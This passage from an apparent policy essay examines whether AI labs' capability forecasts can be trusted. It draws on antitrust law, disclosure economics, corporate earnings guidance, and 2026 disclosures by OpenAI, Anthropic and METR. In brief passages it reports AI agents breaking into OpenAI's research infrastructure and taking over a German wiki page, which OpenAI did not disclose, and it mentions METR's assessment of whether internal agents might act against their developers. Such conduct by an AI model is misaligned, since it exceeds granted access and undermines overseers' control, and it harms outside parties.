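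Publishing a forecast does not completely remove the antitrust risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a public earnings call to suggest how its only rival could help end a price war. A published capability forecast is much less like an invitation to collude than his remarks were, but a lab's announcement that it will slow down if its rivals do would be closer.

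Averages hide individual plans only if enough companies contribute. American antitrust agencies used to accept certain surveys in which a third party collected data at least three months old from at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of any result. They withdrew that guidance in 2023. Frontier AI has few leading labs, so averages would protect them poorly. If three labs put the chance of crossing the hacking threshold at 70, 40 and 25 percent, the published average is 45 percent. The first lab can use its own figure to calculate that its two rivals average 32.5 percent.

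A third party can help more by keeping the figures to itself. It could test each lab's models and announce only whether any lab had crossed a limit. Belfield suggests using a third party or a government process, and limiting any private exchange to what is necessary. But labs can't use a third party to make an agreement that would be illegal if they made it directly.

A government process best protects labs from antitrust claims when the government sets the limit itself, because each lab is then obeying the law instead of keeping a promise to its rivals. In the United States, the Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against such claims when they make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision. Confidential reports to a regulator would fit either arrangement, as long as the regulator did not pass one lab's plans to another.

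### The request for an exemption

AI companies seeking more certainty have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration objected that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the companies had obtained an exemption.

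In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an antitrust exemption for labs that agree to slow down, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries restricting competition in the name of safety. Another thought major developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation in advance.

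Several respondents suggested that labs ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. The labs would have to describe exactly what they wanted to share, which might be easier for a loss curve than for an open-ended promise to coordinate. One respondent stressed that the agencies would need to answer promptly. In March 2020, the agencies promised to answer requests about joint work on COVID-19 within seven days of receiving all the necessary information.

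## Whether a published forecast can be believed: the record of company guidance

A lab's forecast will lead a hospital to spend money or a rival to slow down only if they believe it. Labs have published too few capability forecasts for anyone to say how honest they usually are, but listed companies have a much longer record. Many of them publish guidance, which is a public forecast of their own earnings or sales, and researchers have compared these forecasts with the companies' actual earnings. Like labs, managers who issue guidance want investors to be optimistic and would rather not show competitors where the profits are.

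### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. Each company knows its own value, investors don't, and a company can either prove its value for free or say nothing. If they all say nothing, investors pay the average, 5, for each, so a company worth more than 5 would do better to disclose its value. Once those companies disclose, the silent ones are worth 2.5 on average, so every company worth more than that discloses too, and the average falls to 1.25. This repeats until investors treat silence as the worst possible news and nearly every company discloses. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

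Real companies still often stay silent. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia explained this by adding a cost of disclosure. If proof costs 2, a company worth 4 keeps 2 after disclosing. Companies worth less than 4 are worth 2 on average, so investors pay 2 for a silent company. A company worth 4 therefore gets 2 either way, while companies worth less stay silent and companies worth more disclose. If proof costs 5 or more, nobody discloses. The cost could be an auditor's fee or a proprietary cost, which is the harm a firm suffers when rivals use what it discloses.

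Ronald Dye gave a different reason in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985): investors may not be sure that a silent company has any information to disclose. Suppose again that proof is free, but one company in five has no information about its own value. Investors can't tell these companies from the ones that are withholding information, so they pay about 3.1 for any silent company, and informed companies worth less than that gain by staying silent.

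Both reasons apply to the lab in the hacking case. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it expects no danger, has made no forecast or fears helping rivals. Dye's explanation is getting weaker, because labs that signed the EU's code of practice have to make such forecasts. Verrecchia's is still strong, because publishing could put a lab at a very large competitive disadvantage. Market pressure alone is therefore unlikely to make labs publish.

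Unraveling also depends on disclosures that can be proved. A company can prove what it earned last year, and a lab can let outsiders test an existing model, but nobody can prove a forecast when they make it. A lab that privately thinks an outcome is 20 percent likely can publish a forecast of 70 percent. Whether anyone should believe the forecast depends on what happens to the lab later if it lied.

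### Impressing investors without attracting rivals

Alfred Wagenhofer's *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* (1990) studies a firm that wants investors to think well of it but doesn't want to attract a competitor. The companies worth 0 to 10 can illustrate his idea. Each can prove its value for free, but a rival will enter a company's market if it believes the company is worth more than 7, and the rival's entry costs the company 5.

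A company worth 8 stays silent because investors pay 4 for a silent company, while proving its value would bring in the rival and leave it with only 3. A company worth 9.5 discloses because it keeps 4.5 even after the rival enters. The silent companies are then those worth less than 4 and those worth between 7 and 9, while the middling and the very best disclose. The average value of the silent companies is 4, which matches what investors pay and is too low to attract the rival.

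With the same numbers, every company could also disclose, because investors would assume that a silent company is worthless. Wagenhofer shows that full disclosure is always a possible outcome in his model, though less open outcomes may be possible too. Which outcome occurs depends partly on what people have come to expect from a company that says nothing.

A lab has to consider investors, rivals and regulators. Investors would take a 70 percent forecast in the hacking case as a sign that the next model will be powerful, while regulators would learn from it that the lab is close to a threshold it considers dangerous. The lab would like to sound confident to investors and reassuring to regulators.

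A lab may be more honest when it has to give everyone the same forecast. In *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (1994), Frank Gigler argues that a firm's public forecast can be credible because the firm wants to exaggerate to investors and understate to rivals, and a single number can't do both. A confidential channel weakens this check, because a lab could give a regulator a low estimate in private and investors a much higher one. A regulator that receives a forecast in confidence should therefore compare it with what the lab tells investors.

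### What American law lets companies say about the future

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, once banned forecasts from the documents companies file with it, because it doubted that market forces would keep managers honest. It lifted the ban in 1973, as Rogers and Stocken (2002) recount in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, and in 1979 it protected companies from lawsuits over failed forecasts in their filings. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 extended this protection to other forward-looking statements, though opponents said the act would give managers a "license to lie".

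The Act shields a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also shields the company if the person suing can't prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. Many courts treat either condition as enough, so good warnings may protect even a dishonest forecast. Rogers and Stocken describe the protection more narrowly and say that proof that the forecaster knew the forecast was false removes it. The SEC can bring its own case either way.

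The safe harbour doesn't cover statements made in connection with a company's first public share offering, or forecasts by companies that don't yet file regular reports with the SEC. A lab is therefore least protected when it first sells shares to the public, which is also when investors most want to hear about its future models. Under a 1933 law, investors in such an offering can sue the company over a materially misleading statement in its registration documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in these documents is not false just because it turns out wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

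Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, stops managers from giving news to a select group (*The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). A listed company that gives important news to analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must give it to everyone. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003) found that companies published many more forward-looking statements after the rule took effect, so they did not simply stop sharing news when they could no longer share it privately.

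Regulation FD would not stop a listed lab from using a confidential channel. The rule covers disclosures to people in the market, so the lab could tell a security agency about its 70 percent forecast without publishing it. The rule also exempts people who agree to keep the information confidential, which would cover most outside evaluators. But the lab couldn't privately share the forecast with an investment fund without such an agreement.

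None of these rules creates a general duty to publish forecasts. Listed companies must disclose certain "material" facts. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to invest, as Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. They examined more than 7,800 announcements about AI that listed companies made on the form used for major news, and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with 12 more in 2025 by the time they wrote.

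Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to require companies to report more on how AI affects their business, rather than on "abstract capabilities". Their proposal would cover a failure that forced a company to compensate thousands of customers, but would not obviously cover a forecast that next year's model will be good at hacking. Strauss and colleagues also want Congress to undo changes made in 2012 that made it easier for companies to stay private, because large labs could avoid the reporting rules that way.

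### How biased company forecasts are

Rogers and Stocken studied 955 forecasts of annual earnings that 600 American companies issued between 1996 and 2000, after the safe harbour became law. They used each company's first forecast for the year, issued on average 191 days before the year ended. They calculated the error as the forecast earnings per share minus the earnings per share later reported, divided by the share price. If a company with a $20 share price forecast $1.10 per share and earned $1.00, its forecast was too optimistic by 0.5 percent of the share price.

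The forecasts were too optimistic on average, but the bias depended on the company's motives and on how easily it could mislead people without being caught. Rogers and Stocken estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict by combining several indicators, including analysts' disagreement and past errors. Where earnings were hard to predict, companies in financial trouble made more optimistic forecasts than healthy companies did. Their managers may have been trying to persuade investors to keep them in their jobs.

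Under the same conditions, companies in industries with a few dominant firms made gloomier forecasts than companies in more competitive industries. Rogers and Stocken had expected this because a profitable firm in such an industry loses more when a new competitor arrives, which gives it a reason to make its market look unattractive.

Investors corrected for some of this bias. When a company forecast higher earnings than analysts expected, its share price rose less if the forecast was predictably too optimistic, and the correction seemed complete. But investors took forecasts of bad news at face value, apparently because they assumed nobody would lie to make their own company look worse, and realized only later that these forecasts were biased too.

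Readers of lab forecasts could make the same mistake. They may trust a warning that a lab's next model will be dangerous more than a boast, because the warning sounds like an admission. But customers can also infer from the warning that the model will be powerful, which is why Altman could call Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview marketing.

Other studies of average bias reached different results. According to Rogers and Stocken, forecasts from the late 1960s and early 1970s were too optimistic, while most studies of later forecasts found no average bias. One of these covered computer and drug companies in the first year after the 1995 Act supposedly gave companies a licence to lie. But an average can hide bias, because one company's optimism cancels out another's pessimism. Rogers and Stocken also cite Frankel, McNichols and Wilson (1995), which found that companies raising money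 made unbiased forecasts, and they attribute this to the severe threat of lawsuits. This gives slight reason to trust the forecasts in a lab's prospectus, but much less reason to trust those its chief executive makes on a podcast.

### When bad news comes late

A company can mislead investors without publishing a false number, by choosing when to release news. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for signs of this in share prices. Suppose a company leaks good news immediately but holds back bad news until it has to publish. Three pieces of good news, each worth 2 percent of its share price, raise the price in small steps, while three equally large pieces of bad news lower it by 6 percent in a day. Delay should therefore make share prices react more strongly to announcements of bad news than of good news.

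They found that pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. According to a review of their work, *The Effect of News*, they studied announcements of dividend changes and managers' forecasts. The evidence is indirect because researchers can't see what managers know or when they learn it.

Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) tried to get around this in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* by using bets against a company's shares as a sign of bad news inside it. When a company had more of these bets than its other characteristics would explain, it disclosed less bad news, which also suggests that managers withhold it. But earlier studies disagree, and some found that managers publish bad news promptly, because shareholders are more likely to sue after a sudden collapse in the share price.

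Companies may also hold bad news until it will attract less attention. Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) describes research in which firms reported good news quickly but held back bad news until there was already a lot of bad economic news. University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news* reports that chief executives delay because they fear dismissal, and that a large enough severance payment prevents the delay. By that reasoning, lab leaders whom shareholders can't easily remove should be more willing to admit a disappointment. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, although a separate trust generally has the power to choose most of the board.

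Whether a forecast is bad news for a lab depends on who hears it. Investors would be disappointed to learn that the next model will be late or barely better than the last. Regulators would worry more about a model that will be very good at hacking. The share-price evidence concerns news that investors dislike, so it suggests labs will be slow to admit delays. Whether they are also slow to admit dangers depends on how much they fear regulators.

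Some bad news affects a whole industry. If every leading AI lab privately expected its training methods to stop working, one lab's disclosure would expose the problem at all of them. Outlook Business summarises a study by Rogers, Schrand and Zechman of whether managers tacitly agree to withhold such news. Only 11 to 18 of 735 industry-year combinations, or about 2 percent, looked like collusion. Apparent collusion was more likely where managers held much of their wealth in company shares, and it was followed two years later by weaker sales and larger write-offs. Its rarity is encouraging, but silence is easier to maintain among a handful of labs than in a typical industry, and many AI researchers own shares in their employers.

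### What happens when companies stop forecasting

If unraveling worked perfectly, investors would punish any company that stopped issuing guidance. Two studies suggest that they do, a little. In *Is Silence Golden?*, Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal (2011) found that share prices fell on average in the three days around a public announcement that a company would stop giving quarterly guidance. Analysts then disagreed more about the company's earnings and made less accurate forecasts, though the share price didn't become more volatile.

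Houston, Lev and Tucker (2010) found that companies mostly stopped issuing quarterly guidance after they had performed poorly. The companies did not noticeably increase their long-term investment afterward, although managers often say that giving up guidance will free them to think about the long term. They also published less about the future in other ways. A lab that stopped publishing forecasts would deserve similar suspicion. Most labs have never published regular forecasts, so outsiders have no such change to react to.

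Competition also leads companies to disclose less. Huang, Jennings and Yu (2017) studied large cuts in American import tariffs, which suddenly exposed domestic manufacturers to more foreign competition. The manufacturers responded by issuing fewer earnings forecasts, as Verrecchia's model predicts if competition makes disclosure more harmful to the company. The tariff cuts are good evidence because the companies didn't choose them. AI labs also face plenty of competition, and a capability forecast is probably more useful to a rival than an earnings forecast, so labs may have even more reason to withhold theirs.

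These results suggest that a few dominant firms may publish forecasts that are too gloomy, while firms facing growing competition may publish none. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, where a few labs lead and compete fiercely with each other. A government that wants regular forecasts from these labs will probably have to require them.

### Why capabilities are harder to check than earnings

Guidance is believable mainly because investors can soon compare it with results. Within months, the company publishes its earnings, and an auditor checks the annual figures. Rogers and Stocken describe a model by Phillip Stocken (2000) in which a manager cannot prove a forecast but almost always tells the truth. This works if the manager is patient, if investors judge the manager's record over a long enough time, and if the later earnings report is good enough evidence of whether the forecast was honest.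 When managers are caught lying, analysts stop trusting them and the company's shares sell for less than its competitors', a penalty traders call a "liar's discount".

A lab meets these conditions less well. Its leaders may believe that the next two or three years will decide which company wins, and so worry little about a bad reputation in 2030. A short record also makes it hard to tell an honest lab from a dishonest one. Suppose a lab always announces a 70 percent chance when the true chance is 50 percent, and readers decide it is honest if at least seven of its ten forecasts come true. The dishonest lab would pass this test 17 percent of the time, and a lab whose forecasts did come true 70 percent of the time would fail it 35 percent of the time. With 40 forecasts and a pass mark of 25, these error rates fall to about 8 and 12 percent, if the outcomes are independent. A company that issues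 quarterly guidance produces 40 results in ten years, while a lab that makes one forecast a year produces 10.

Earnings also have an agreed, if imperfect, definition, but there is none for "able to break into well-defended computer networks". A lab chooses the networks, the number of attempts and how much help the model gets, and it can choose them after seeing how the model performs. Even in finance, where accounts are audited, Kasznik (1999), whom Rogers and Stocken cite, found evidence that some managers issue a forecast and then adjust their accounts to meet it. A lab has much more freedom to adjust its results than a manager who must follow accounting rules.

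A capability forecast can also change its own outcome. If the hacking forecast persuades the lab to stop training, the model never appears, and critics can say the lab was wrong. A lab should therefore make its forecast conditional on its plans, for example by giving a 70 percent chance of the capability if it trains the model on schedule. This would be fairer, but it would also give the lab another excuse, because schedules often change.

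Some capability forecasts are much more like company guidance. For example, a lab could predict how its next released model will score on a test that an outside organisation wrote and will run. The result would be public within months, and the lab couldn't redefine success afterwards. Such forecasts would be less useful to a hospital than a direct estimate of danger, but the hospital could use them to judge whether to believe the lab's estimates of danger.

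A reputation for accuracy helps when people need to act on a forecast quickly. Ng, Tuna and Verdi (2013), in *Management forecast credibility and underreaction to news*, found that investors react too weakly to managers' forecasts at first and catch up later. This underreaction was smaller for companies whose forecasts were more credible. If hospitals behave like investors, they could spend the first few months after an accurate warning deciding whether to believe it when the lab that published it has no record.

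### What Anthropic told investors about its future models

Anthropic filed for its first share offering on October 26, 2026. Parekh reports that SpaceX sold shares to the public in June and that OpenAI now expects to do so next year. Anthropic's filing has 90 pages on risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic tells investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

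It also contains something close to a capability forecast, which became bolder over two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the text. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. In the second, on November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had seen from current models.

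A company crosses the threshold for AI research acceleration when AI helps to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Zinner points out that this matters because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress appears in test scores, so a rule based only on observation would come too late.

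Anthropic therefore published the conclusion of a forecast, but it didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The forecasts behind the decision stayed largely private. Investors can't calculate anything from the statement, and nobody will be able to score its accuracy.

The form of the disclosure also makes it harder to interpret. A company that is about to sell shares has a legal reason to warn investors about everything that could go wrong, so "may imminently" could reflect a probability of 20 percent or 90 percent. The same sentence is good news for some investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that AI-driven research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger to make Anthropic sound like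 a normal company. By contrast, sceptics mentioned in 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the second version, suspect that a prospectus is partly an advertisement and that talk of self-improving AI may be a sales pitch.

Wagenhofer's model helps explain why one statement attracts both complaints. Anthropic has to impress investors without alarming regulators, and vague language lets each group interpret the statement as it prefers. The statement is still more believable than one made in an interview, because a company that knew it was nowhere near the threshold would run a real risk of being sued if it claimed in a prospectus to have met it.

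The statement also appeared where few defenders would look. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to anyone but investors, and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus for the public. Securities law aims to protect people who buy shares, and a hospital manager has no reason to read the second amendment to a registration statement.

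As a private company, OpenAI is not subject to Regulation FD, so it can give chosen investors forecasts that others learn of only through leaks. According to The Information, it has told investors to expect revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $284 billion in 2030, or about 85 percent a year. It expected advertising revenue to rise from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $102 billion in 2030, although it began testing advertisements only in February 2026. The Information's Martin Peers doubted that anyone could take such distant figures seriously and advised OpenAI to stop issuing them. Such growth presumably depends on much better models, but the revenue figures don't show which abilities OpenAI expects or when.

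### How five public predictions turned out

Lab leaders also make predictions in interviews and on blogs. The table covers five well-known ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all with a first deadline before the end of 2026. They are not a random sample, because people remember bold predictions better than dull ones.

| Prediction | Deadline | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | AI beat top experts in some contests but still had serious weaknesses | Too early |
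| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Some companies used agents heavily, but nobody had agreed on a measure | Impossible to score |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code | September 2025 | AI wrote just over 80 percent of Anthropic's own new code by June 2026 | Too early |
| Sam Altman, October 2025: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had succeeded | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
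| OpenAI, November 2025: very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026 | Too late |

Musk's prediction is the vaguest of those with a clear deadline, but it failed on any ordinary reading. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that AI could outperform the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but was still "spikey", meaning very good at some things and poor at others. The company estimated that such systems were about 80 percent of the way to an AI researcher.

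Amodei made his prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said it would come true in three to six months and added that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. Fortune (2026) reported fifteen months later that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems. Amodei was talking about code in general, and most companies probably use AI less than Anthropic does. He got the timing wrong but the direction right, and a software company that had started retraining its staff in 2025 because of his prediction would not have regretted it.

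The research intern is the best test of the five, since it had a date and the company reported back on time. But Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged its own work. OpenAI calculated the agents' success rates with an AI classifier and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the agents failed at many of those tasks, the published rates are too high. eWeek adds that OpenAI's count of agents' working days measures how much work the company gives them, not how many researchers they could replace.

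OpenAI's prediction about discoveries erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Within a year, its own agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which was far more than a very small discovery. The prediction was literally true, because an AI that can solve such a problem can also make small discoveries, but anyone who relied on it would have expected to wait until 2028 for something significant. OpenAI had said it could be wrong, and it may have been surprised. But a company that wanted to avoid alarming regulators or encouraging rivals would have written much the same thing, and readers can't tell from the text which explanation is right.

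This last kind of error is more dangerous for defenders, because a hospital that prepares for a threat two years late may already have lost its data, whereas one that prepares two years early has only spent some money too soon. The five predictions also don't err in a consistent direction, so readers of lab predictions can't apply a standard correction. Investors in Rogers and Stocken's study could discount good-news forecasts because they knew roughly how optimistic those forecasts would be.

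Two deadlines are still to come. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and described it as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and working on its own for days or weeks. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but mathematics is only one discipline, and Anthropic did not say who would judge whether AI had met the standard in the others. OpenAI's automated AI researcher is due by March 2028, which leaves time for someone outside the company to define what would count as one and arrange a test.

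## What labs have disclosed and withheld

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the public how much of their research AI was doing. They said far less about the capabilities they expected their next models to have, although Anthropic showed the evaluator METR some such forecasts during METR's eleven weeks inside the company.

### What the safety frameworks promise

The leading labs have safety frameworks, policies that state which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do once a model has them. A lab has to anticipate these abilities to follow its policy, because safeguards take time to build. But the labs promise little in their frameworks about sharing forecasts with anyone else.

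In the first draft of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed in December 2023 to forecasting how risks would develop so that it could get safety and security measures ready in time. In the April 2025 version, it promised to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead whenever it released a major model. The forecasts were therefore for OpenAI's own planning, and the public would get test results for finished models.

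Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, depends more directly on forecasts, because expected progress can count towards its threshold for research acceleration (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. They mainly assess models that Anthropic already has. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to.

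Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has the company set an alert level for its tests low enough to catch a model before it becomes dangerous. Choosing that level requires estimating how much the tested ability could improve before the next round of tests. If a model reaches a dangerous level and poses a serious risk that Google hasn't reduced, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. That wording would not cover the hacking case, because the model doesn't exist yet. Google's public forecast of Gemini's cyber capability went further than its policy requires.

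xAI's draft framework of February 2025 came closest to a promise to publish forecasts. It included, in a list of things the company might publish, a survey of employees' projections of future capability gains and benchmark results. Such a survey would give outsiders a typical estimate and show how much insiders disagreed, without revealing any technical evidence. But "might" left xAI free to publish nothing, and the best-known predictions from the company are Elon Musk's own.

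In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise in which METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. So all four were willing to let an outsider examine a present risk. A company that signs the EU's code of practice must also show the regulator its forecasts that give dates, but no one else is sure to see them.

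### OpenAI's figures on research acceleration

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use AI agents. It reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. There were about three agent workdays for every human workday, whereas before June all the agents together had worked fewer hours than the research staff.

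Each active experimenter was also running more experiments, and the count in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company pointed out that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI warned that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret. As AI takes over the tasks that are easiest to automate, the remaining ones take up more of researchers' time and limit progress. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half spent writing code and half waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks, so it is less than twice as fast overall. OpenAI did not estimate in the post how much faster its models were improving.

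OpenAI published unusual detail about a slowdown. On July 20, after discovering that agents had broken into its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Restrictions on one model, Astra, followed on August 7. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop and left the total only slightly lower. OpenAI concluded that discussions about pacing should also cover what labs do with the compute that a restriction frees.

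OpenAI gave only percentages, but a reader can use them to estimate Astra-class models' share of the computing power. If these models had 100 units before the restrictions, they lost 59.2, and the others gained about 50 of those. That gain was a 17.2 percent increase, so the others must have started with about 290 units. Astra-class models therefore started with roughly a quarter of the computing power OpenAI was describing. This share may not matter much to a rival, but the calculation shows how a lab can reveal a figure it left out.

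In a November 18 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed without help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was now using $2,400 worth of AI a day.

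Outsiders can turn these measurements into forecasts, though not necessarily good ones. A straight line from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October would reach 100 percent in about March 2028, the month by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. But two points are too few to show whether progress will follow a straight line, and an agent that always completes an afternoon's work might still be unable to choose a good research question.

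The March 2028 date comes from a livestream in the autumn of 2025. The Information was struck by how specific Pachocki's prediction was. A year later OpenAI wrote that it was making "strong progress" towards a system that could advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. It added that whether to proceed must depend on whether it can preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. The date is therefore partly a technical forecast and partly a plan that OpenAI could drop.

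OpenAI has been less open about some of its failures. The same week as the September post, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had not disclosed the incident.

### Anthropic's three measurements

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that people need direct evidence from inside the companies. In September, Anthropic proposed that every frontier lab publish the same three measurements, covering AI-led research, oversight of AI agents, and compute, and gave its own figures for each.

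Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum. The summary contrasts this figure with ordinary capability tests, which measure what a model can do rather than how a company builds it.

Anthropic warned that it expected the numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data on research automation to predict that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. If he is right, Anthropic could reach that point before OpenAI reaches its own goal. Todd's forecast gives the dates a government would want, but he had to assume that the trend would continue, and Anthropic's staff may know of reasons why it won't.

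Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company. They would see roughly what its internal risk teams see, and would monitor measurements like these. For now, Anthropic decides which outsiders get access and what they can see. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

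### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR has reviewed what two of Anthropic's risk reports said about automated research. The first review covered the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR published the second review in November, together with its long assessment of Anthropic.

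In May 2026, METR agreed with that conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the possible answers too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

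With only the report as evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had seen that the public had not: an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions, and a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one. METR could still explain most of its objections to readers, who could decide for themselves whether a small survey was good evidence.

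The next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." METR also read a private version, and Brinsa (2026) uses METR's account to compare the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

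The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to 2 and how unsure the company was. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true if the acceleration were 1.3. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to only about 11 days of progress at the old pace. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

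Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for research acceleration at a factor of 2. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On November 10, almost three months after the public report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Anyone who had read the private version of the report in August would have been much less surprised.

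Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR publish the comparison. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted to hide the difference could have refused to do either.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

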